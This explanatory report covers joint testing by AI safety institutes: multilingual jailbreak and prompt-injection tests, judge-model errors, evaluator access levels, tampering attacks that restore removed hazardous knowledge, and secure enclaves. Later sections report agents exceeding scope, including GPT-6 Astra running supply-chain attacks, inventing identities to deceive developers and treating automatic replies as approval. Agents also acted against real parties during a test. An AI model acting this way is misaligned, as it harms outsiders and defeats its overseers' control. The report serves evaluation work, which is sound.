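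The full results are in a later report by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two open-weight models that anyone could already download. They began with 699 prompts in English. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated all or part of the set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

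Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. People fluent in the language then judged the answers themselves, and their judgements decided the score. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. The institutes did not reveal which model got which score, although they had not needed either company's permission to test.

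The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, though all stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. But a tester working only in English would have missed some of the failures. On jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. In Kiswahili the two models were up to 31 points apart in some categories, a gap that English tests could not have revealed and that would matter to a government choosing between them for a Kiswahili service.

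English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other about 14 points lower. A low score doesn't always mean danger, because irrelevant answers also count as unacceptable. When asked in Telugu about a person in Yokohama, one model produced nonsense and then switched to English to discuss the actress Reese Witherspoon. That answer would help neither a customer nor a criminal, but poor fluency will offer less protection as models improve at Telugu.

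Translating an English test is also not enough to make it a good local one. Canada's institute, which checked the Cantonese answers, found that a copyright prompt used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping a Canadian user copy it would not infringe copyright there.

### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents. An agent connected to email and a bank account can commit fraud itself, not just tell a user how, as a chatbot can. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cyber security. The United States did not take part.

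*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes testing AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise dropped Cantonese and Malay from the previous exercise's languages and added Hindi. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data. In a third group, the agent had to notice a risk by itself, such as a password in one of the tweets a user asked it to post from a file. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

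The institutes tested two unnamed models. The larger, closed-weight model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33 to 57 per cent across languages. The smaller, open-weight model passed 23 per cent, ranging from about 14 to 35. These rates are far below those in the chatbot exercise, but they partly measure competence as well as safety. In the third group of tasks, an agent that couldn't use its tools failed even if it had done nothing unsafe. The agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English.

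English had a slight lead overall, but it came entirely from the larger model. Each model attempted each task only once in each language, and three tasks amount to about two percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a Meta team (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) gave seven newer agents the same work in English and ten other languages and found a clearer gap, though in ability rather than safety. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points, and larger models did not close the gap. People had checked only some of the machine translations, so poor translation may explain part of the gap.

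In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) and Seah and colleagues. They tested two open models on 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time to see its effect. The choice of puzzles mattered most. One model used up its text allowance in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder set, but doubling the allowance barely helped.

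Repeated attempts were more useful. On about half of the puzzles in the easier set, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt could easily have been misleading. The results became steadier up to about five attempts, but hardly any steadier after that. An institute that has an unreleased model for less than a week could therefore run five attempts instead of ten and use the time saved for another test.

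### Where automatic scoring failed

People can't read every answer in a large test, so testers often use another model to judge them. In the second exercise, the model's judgements differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The rate of disagreement was above 5 per cent in six of the ten languages.

Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it was detailed enough to help someone test the man's DNA.

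Errors like these can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose people accept 75 of 100 answers, and the judge accepts those 75 plus ten that people rejected. The judge's score is then 85 per cent. The two models in the second exercise differed by about 11 points, so an error of this size could nearly erase the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one.

Judging agents was harder still. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. They sometimes passed agents that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, because the harm was incomplete. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people.

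Human reviewers also make mistakes, and most languages had only a few reviewers. After the second exercise, participants asked for the judges' verdicts to go on a separate sheet so that they wouldn't influence the reviewers, and Singapore made that change for the third. Some reviewers in the second exercise may therefore have followed the judge's verdicts, in which case the true rate of disagreement was higher than the published one.

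These errors matter a great deal to India, because two of the three languages with the worst errors are Indian and no Indian institution took part. An Indian institute could check Hindi and Telugu judgements without access to any unreleased model, and other testers would have good reason to use its work.

### No published exercise in 2026

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network had published no further joint test by October 2026. Australia's institute wrote in June that it was taking part in joint tests through the network, so another test may have been under way or may remain unpublished.

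| Exercise | Models | Languages | Size | Scoring | Any unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 on one benchmark | Three public benchmarks; number of questions not stated | Automatic | No |
| Safeguards, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | 699 English prompts; more than 6,000 translations | One model as judge, with people deciding | No |
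| Agents: fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Two models as judges, with people deciding | Not stated for the closed model |
| Agents: cyber security, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Not stated | 119 puzzles, ten attempts each | Whether the agent solved the puzzle | No |

Only the closed model in the agent exercise could have been unreleased. That seems unlikely, because Seah and colleagues cite its developer's description of the languages it supports, and the institutes in Singapore and South Korea ran it separately. Both institutes could probably have bought ordinary access.

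In 2026 the network concentrated on guidance. Members published points of agreement on automated testing in February and completed their first best-practice document by July, when they met in Seoul. The document explains how outside testers should choose benchmarks, record settings, draw out a model's full ability and keep logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Following it would help an institute avoid the kind of error Singapore found in the pilot. France's institute also advised testers with little time or money to first ask which decision a test will inform, then start with a cheap version. This advice is useful to small institutes and is also available to India.

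The members also dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and will "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). (The US government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) These aims don't include giving other members access to American models before release.

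### Who did the work

Singapore gained practice that few institutes of its size have. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and Britain were the only members to lead part of all three exercises and run models in each. Singapore also wrote the language exercise's guide for reviewers in other countries on how to judge an answer.

Australia ran tests in both later exercises. It had no institute at the time and used researchers from Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). When the institute opened, it could draw on the experience of people elsewhere in government.

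Kenya and Canada are not recorded as having run a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", in which a member contributes to a test but can neither decide what it measures nor repeat it. They acknowledge that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles and that the published reports may leave out some of the two countries' work.

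The gap is narrower for the language exercise than this suggests, because the models are open-weight and Singapore put the prompts and its software online. Kenya and India could repeat that test if they had enough computing power. Neither could repeat a test of an unreleased model that only Britain was allowed to use.

### Singapore's tests of applications

Much of Singapore's other testing covers products that companies have built on released models. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started a scheme that pairs specialist testing firms with companies using generative AI, according to a statement by the digital ministry (MDDI, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, 2025). By mid-2026 the scheme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, and the foundation planned to start accrediting private testers in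 the third quarter (Roy Choudhury, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, 2026).

Suppose a hospital builds an appointment assistant on a model that went on sale last year. Testers can try to make the assistant reveal another patient's records, and the hospital can fix any fault they find before patients use it. This testing happens before the assistant is released but long after the model was. Testers need consent from the hospital rather than the model developer, and their results won't show whether the developer's next model could help someone make a pathogen.

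This work may still prevent more everyday harm in Singapore than early access to a frontier model would. It also gives local firms experience with agents and hidden instructions, which they would need if a developer ever let them test an unreleased model.

Singapore has also tested the models themselves, again after release. In November 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together more than 50 people from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific to look for cultural bias in four models, including Claude and Llama. IMDA planned to turn their findings into benchmarks, which could be useful to a developer before its next launch even if it doesn't invite Singapore to run them.

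### Britain's agreements with Singapore and Australia

Two institutes can agree to share more with each other than with the whole network. Britain and Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation in November 2024. According to Thian's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*, it covers research, international standards, knowledge exchange between the institutes, and frameworks for testing AI throughout a product's life. That includes the period before release, but a testing framework does not give either institute access to unreleased models.

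Australia signed a memorandum with Britain on 25 May 2026. The two countries aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, do joint research and support the network, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the institutes will share research findings and that the agreement makes staff exchanges possible.

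None of these public accounts mentions access to models, though they are summaries and the full texts may contain more. The promise to share "research findings" could cover results from an unreleased model, but Britain could also meet it by sharing papers it was about to publish anyway.

Australia's new institute may gain most from staff exchanges. An Australian who spent six months in London could learn how to plan a test in the few days before a launch, and might even work on an unreleased model if its developer agreed. Back home, she would have to keep the details of that model to herself but could use everything she had learned about testing.

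### Why a tester may be unable to share

An institute with early access often has no copy of the model to share with other institutes, because the weights usually stay on the developer's computers and the testers use the model through a private connection. If a British tester let a colleague in Singapore use that connection, the developer could cut it off.

Findings are easier to send but can be just as sensitive. A detailed report on a safeguard includes the prompts that got past it, and the developer needs time to fix the fault before more people see them. Even a single score can reveal to competitors that a new model exists and how good it is. A careful developer would therefore want a confidentiality term that limits detailed findings to the institute that ran the test, or perhaps to its government.

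Direct evidence of such terms is scarce because the contracts are private. Adan and colleagues couldn't examine them, but they did look at company programmes that give African researchers credits or access to models. None of the commercial programmes made public its rules on what researchers may publish. Britain keeps many results confidential, which would fit a contract of this kind, but a government may also want secrecy for its own reasons.

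Britain's institute shared its pre-release findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US institute, which belongs to the developer's home government. No similar transfer to Singapore or Australia has been made public, though one would be much better evidence of what a smaller institute can expect.

Some of the reluctance comes from the institutes themselves. In 2026, Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but "selective disclosure" overall, withholding jailbreak techniques and test questions about weapons or cyberattacks. Criminals could misuse such material, and a developer could spoil the test by training a model on the questions. The advice is about publication, so members could still exchange this material privately if they trusted one another's security.

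### The case for pooling, and its weak point

The need to test in many languages is the best reason for institutes to pool work. If every language in the second exercise had received the full set of prompts, people would have had to read 699 × 10 × 2 = 13,980 answers. Few institutes, if any, have fluent staff for all ten languages. Because the members divided the work, none had to cover more than three.

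Pooling also spares developers from repeating the same test for several governments, which is one of their main objections to foreign testers. Australia has proposed accepting the network's tests under its planned legal duties.

Some duplication is still worth keeping. Singapore found its error in the pilot because two other institutes had run the same test. In the language exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia repeated any of the work, in one language each. If Singapore's software had cut off long answers again, reviewers might have noticed, but the other eight languages had no second score for comparison.

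If members rely on one institute's access, they also all lose out when that institute loses it. Suppose an institute has an 80 per cent chance of getting a given model early. If every member relies on that institute, they all have the same 80 per cent chance. If three institutes each have an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance that at least one gets the model early is about 99 per cent.

But the institutes' chances of having access are probably correlated, because the US government can cut them all off at once. If 15 points of each institute's 20 per cent risk come from an American hold on all foreign testers, three separate arrangements give only an 85 per cent chance that at least one institute has the model, barely better than the 80 per cent from relying on Britain alone. The launch of Mythos 5.1 without any foreign testers was a case of this kind. Separate access would help much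 more if one institute had quarrelled with a developer or suffered a leak.

Members could also send tests to whichever institute has access to the model. Singapore might write 200 prompts in Malay and Tamil, and Britain could run them on an unreleased model and return only the failure rate. Kenya's fraud tasks already worked roughly this way, though on models that Singapore could use without special permission. The developer would probably still have to approve sharing the failure rate, but that asks much less of it than giving another government access. Singapore would learn something about the model before its launch, if Britain still had access to it.

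## How the depth of access changes what testers find

What an institute finds when it tests an unreleased model depends heavily on what the developer lets it do with the model, and shallow access can make a dangerous model look safe. The best experiments on this used models that are now old or quite small, but tests that Britain's institute ran in 2026 offer some evidence on frontier models.

### Three levels of access

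In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. They divide access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They then combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Use of the model | Information from the developer | Time | Standard in the EU code |
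|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending inputs and reading outputs, including the model's written reasoning; versions without safeguards; filters on or off | Risky topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Further training on the testers' own data; the probability of each possible next word; the filters' verdicts | Settings of the finished product; detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
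| AL3 | Reading and changing the model's internal calculations; full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

AL1 gives testers much more access than ordinary customers get. Testers at this level have only black-box access, meaning they can't see inside the model, but they can use a version that the developer never trained to refuse.

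The probabilities in AL2 help testers find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 tries. A tester who asks the question 100 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A tester who can see the probabilities could spot it after asking once.

At AL3, testers can look for knowledge that the model doesn't express, or for signs that it is deliberately doing badly.

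The last column refers to the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means for each model. Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to three standards that the code mentions, with AL1 as the minimum. This matching is their own interpretation, and they warn that meeting one of the standards may not be enough to comply.

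Real arrangements rarely fit a single level. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the American and British institutes filter scores and details of their safeguards, which belong partly to AL2. But the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the 20 business days in AL1. More of one kind of access can't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, even if a developer describes all its training data, testers who can't look inside the model have little chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

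### When safeguards hide an ability

A model that refuses a dangerous question may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried to measure knowledge and refusal separately in OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The researchers measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The questions were mild enough that the models almost never refused them. To measure the safeguards, the researchers had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 requests that a filter classed as unsafe, and checked how often each model helped.

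Three of the models, o1, Claude and Gemini, complied with only 10 to 15 per cent of the 39 requests, but o1 scored 70 to 75 per cent on knowledge, against 55 for Claude and 45 for Gemini. Its score was close to that of GPT-4o, which complied with half of the requests. Anyone who got past o1's safeguards, or stole the model, would probably get more dangerous help from it than from Gemini. A tester who saw only the compliance results would miss this difference and think the three models were about equally safe.

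A tester who measured only knowledge would mistakenly treat o1 and GPT-4o alike. OpenAI needed to improve GPT-4o's refusals, but for o1 it mainly needed to prevent theft and attempts to remove the safeguards.

The study is better evidence that this error exists than of how large it is. It used only 39 requests, and picking the right answer from a list is very different from making a weapon. Bowen and colleagues had no model versions without safeguards, so they used the multiple-choice test as a substitute. They checked this substitute on open-weight Llama 3 models, where versions trained not to refuse kept their scores on the chemistry questions.

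Testers also need to know exactly what a developer means by "safeguards off". Bowen and colleagues point to a Meta study of cyber risks in which models supposedly tested without guardrails still refused some requests. An institute can check for this by counting refusals before the main test.

### When testers fail to draw an ability out

Even with every safeguard removed, a model may fail a test that it could have passed with more time or better tools.

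CAISI nearly made a similar mistake in 2025, when its experts at first thought attackers couldn't use two security holes they had found in ChatGPT Agent because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the holes with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI. Early access had helped the team understand how the product worked, although they tested the attack on the released version. Rushed testers can miss product flaws like these as well as a model's abilities.

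Britain's institute published a clearer example on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With its safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and 5 hours 18 minutes at its fastest. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed but took a median of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

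If the institute had stopped every run after five hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero out of 12, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. With a 16-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half of its runs, but at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have counted as failures. UK AISI had already found that the compute limits testers set affect how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to be improving.

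A tester with a week of access could fit in 42-hour runs by doing several at once. But it couldn't build a network like Zero Energy in that time, so an institute has to prepare its tests before its access begins. Singapore, India and Australia can prepare tests without any developer's permission.

The British institute described its results as minimum capabilities, because the models could do better with better tools, a larger budget or human help. But the set-up also made the attack easier. No human defenders were watching the network, one Windows protection was off, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The results could therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended company, even if they understate what the models can do.

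### Testing the same models in two ways

The most direct evidence on depth of access comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same models with and without changing them. The researchers began with a small open-weight version of Llama 3 that correctly answered 70 per cent of a set of questions on hazardous biology. They applied eight methods designed to remove this knowledge and saved eight versions of the model from each. Adding one version released by other researchers gave them 65 models to test.

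They then tried 11 ways of bringing the knowledge back. Five changed only the text the model received, which a black-box tester could also do. The other six changed the model itself, by disturbing its internal calculations, removing some of its parameters or giving it a little more training.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best version from four of the eight methods. Guessing would give about 25 per cent.

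| Method of removing the knowledge | After removal | Best result from changing the input | Best result from changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

A black-box tester would probably conclude that representation rerouting had worked. It lowered the score by 44 points, and the best change to the input recovered only two of them, but changing the model recovered 40. The only method in the table that held up reasonably well, tamper attack resistance, also damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently.

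Further training brought back at least as much knowledge as the best change to the input in 64 of the 65 models. The researchers also tried a private attack from Britain's institute, known only to the co-authors linked to it. Further training did at least as well as that attack on 60 models. This comparison is more realistic, since developers don't know what attackers will invent next.

Some of the further training used biology papers, so it might have taught the models new facts instead of uncovering old ones. But the researchers probably used far too little material to teach a model enough biology to gain 40 points. A more serious limitation is that all 65 models came from the same small model, and the eight versions from each method have a lot in common. The result of 64 out of 65 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from 65 unrelated models.

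The results are also harder to interpret for a closed model, whose customers can't change its parameters. A high score after further training is useful as a warning that a future trick could reach knowledge still in the model, but it doesn't show that customers can get the same answers. Che and colleagues found that adding results from modifying the model only modestly improved their predictions of how well the worst input attack would work, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison. For an open-weight or stolen model, the higher score measures the danger much more directly, because anyone who has the model can retrain it.

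Later research has made such tests easier to repeat. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many ways of modifying a model, and defences against them, with standard measures of harmfulness and general ability. An institute could use it on newer open-weight models. Repeating the experiment on a closed frontier model would be more informative, but the developer would have to grant the access whose value is in dispute. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried full access to a closed model's internals. The case for AL3 therefore rests mostly on experiments with open models.

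### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

Britain's institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the filters against cyberattacks switched off, and published the results on 28 September 2026. The main finding concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software the real target uses.

The test ran in a simulation without internet access. The institute gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack on simulated software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments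 from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. With those safeguards on, the testers might have seen only that a filter stopped the model, not how far it would have gone. Access to the model's written reasoning also helped. Astra often asked for permission to attack and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A tester who saw only Astra's actions might have blamed a simple misunderstanding.

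The published percentages compare models, not levels of access, so they don't show how much lower Astra's rate would have been with the filters on. They also don't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, since the summary of failures may have pushed it towards more drastic methods. The institute mainly cautioned that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. That could have made it behave better than usual because it suspected a test, or worse than usual because no real people were at risk.

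OpenAI's own test results were more favourable. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results could be right. Most coding tasks offer little reason to attack anyone, whereas the institute was looking for a kind of failure that had happened before. Astra is also more capable, so it may have completed attacks that Sol would have failed at.

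The most worrying findings in the system card came from independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI left these tests out of its launch announcement, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

The episode is some evidence that depending on consent does not make testers timid. The institute named OpenAI and published an embarrassing result, yet by 1 December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled. But this is only one case, and OpenAI had already disclosed similar findings.

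### Leaks, accidents and extra work

Deeper access gives testers more to leak. Testers who can retrain a model and study its filters learn which tricks defeat the safeguards, and a criminal who got their notes could use them. The testers could also misuse a version of the model without safeguards.

Such a version can do harm even if everyone involved is honest. In the summer of 2026, Britain's institute ran seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. It also disabled the cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The institute meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but hadn't told them exactly how they could use the internet. Some of them took sustained action against real people and organisations.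 GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack.

On 1 October the institute announced changes to the security of its test environment and acknowledged that it had more to do. In a statement on its preparations for critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI had promised to recommend security controls to outside testers who run higher-risk evaluations of Astra. A new institute such as Australia's would probably have to show that it could meet similar controls before a developer gave it a powerful model with the filters off. Cutting the test environment off from the internet protects outsiders, but it may also help the model recognise a simulation.

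Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer limit the extra work by appointing one person to coordinate outside tests and by using standard terms instead of negotiating every test from scratch. Longer tests take more supervision and have to start on an earlier version of the model. But some deeper access saves time. Next-word probabilities, for example, let testers get a precise result from fewer runs.

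Before the British incident and Astra, Charnock and colleagues concluded that AL2 was clearly feasible for developers and unlikely to create significant security risks. Their argument is weaker now because a more capable model could do much more damage if it leaked.

### Secure enclaves and other protections

A developer can give testers even deep access without giving them a copy of the model. Testers can retrain the model or examine parts of its internal calculations through an interface while it stays on the developer's computers. The developer can keep a record of everything they do and give them accounts that expire automatically. Testers can read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices.

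These measures protect the developer, but the institute still has to trust it not to log the test questions. A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted and is designed so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The developer and the institute first agree on a testing program and on which results may leave the enclave. The hardware then produces a cryptographic certificate showing that it is running that program and nothing else. The developer sends in its model and the institute sends in its questions, both encrypted. Only the agreed results come out, so the developer can't train its next model on the questions and the institute can't copy the model.

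Enclaves have practical drawbacks. Everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think such privacy tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to run before testers can rely on them at scale. Testing in an enclave also can't show whether the developer has supplied the model it intends to release. The institute could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model and compare it with the released model's fingerprint, but it would need the developer's cooperation again after launch.

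Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a score came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. These proofs are also still too demanding for routine use on very large models.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, the highest of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally, and recommend pilot projects to develop the methods they would need.

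Smaller institutes would find enclaves most useful for sharing tests. If Singapore's Malay and Tamil prompts ran in an enclave instead of passing through Britain's institute, neither the developer nor the British testers would see them. The developer would still have to agree to put its unreleased model in the enclave.

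## Testing models that are already released or open-weight

An institute that can't get access to a model before its release can still test it afterwards. It can use a closed model as a customer or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Testing a closed model as a customer

An ordinary customer gets a model only with its safeguards on, and so can't easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are blocking it. When CAISI compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with several American models in July 2026, it tested the American models in two forms, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters around them to measure what the models could do, and the versions on public sale to measure their safeguards.

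The public version is still worth testing, because it is what a criminal with an account would use. A test with the filters off can't show how much protection the public has in practice.

An institute that tests a closed model as an ordinary customer may soon lose access. Developers of closed models can monitor their users and ban them, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. An institute that sends 400 questions about pathogens looks a lot like someone planning an attack, and the terms of use may forbid such questions. The institute can ask for an exemption, but then it depends on the developer's consent again.

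Accounts may also have usage limits. If an account allowed 500 requests a day, sending one model the 6,000 translated prompts from the international network's language exercise would take at least 12 days. An institute can't buy access if the developer offers a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

A product can also change while its name stays the same. The research organisation Epoch AI lists three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The April and June versions scored between 140 and 141 on Epoch's index of general ability, and the September version scored 143, although that difference is within the margin of error. A developer can also adjust its filters without releasing a new version of the model. If an institute finds that a chatbot refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests in March and 82 per cent in June, the chatbot may have become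 less safe, or the institute may have changed something in its own software. Recording the version number and repeating a fixed set of questions would help the institute tell which had happened, but only until the developer withdraws the old version.

The public is already exposed to a model by the time a customer can start testing it, but the developer of a closed model can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

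### Running an open-weight model

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows what it takes to test an open-weight model properly. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because the developer, Z.ai, seemed to serve that version to its own users. Before relying on its own results, CAISI reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had published. Scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

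A tester who runs the model privately sends no data to the developer, so the developer can't learn the test questions. The developer also can't change the model between tests. But results from a private copy may not match what customers of Z.ai's online service get, especially on safeguards, because Z.ai can add filters to the service.

Testers can also retrain an open-weight model, remove its refusals or examine its internal calculations, but institutes don't always do so. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and measured only how easily people could misuse the model by changing their prompts. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability in its July study, and said it had probably underestimated them slightly.

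The largest open-weight models need powerful servers, but using them can be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Even a small institute could afford ten such attempts with any of these models, though it would also have to pay the people who build and check the tests.

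The drawback is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. If testers find a serious danger the day after release, the developer can publish a safer version. But people who have the old one can keep using it and pass it on, and no company can monitor what they do with it.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's first large evaluation of this kind, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap was wider on security. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than those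 built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted.

These evaluations have a political purpose. The Trump administration told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the first results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to be cautious about CAISI's choice of tests and its summaries. Other institutes can download the same models and check the results, but they can't repeat CAISI's private benchmarks.

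CAISI's later reports were less one-sided. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, which made it harder to pick tests that would make DeepSeek look bad. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation also shows why a government might want its own tests. According to DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. The difference came largely from benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including a private one in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. CAISI published these results a week after the model's release, so testing an open-weight model need not take long.

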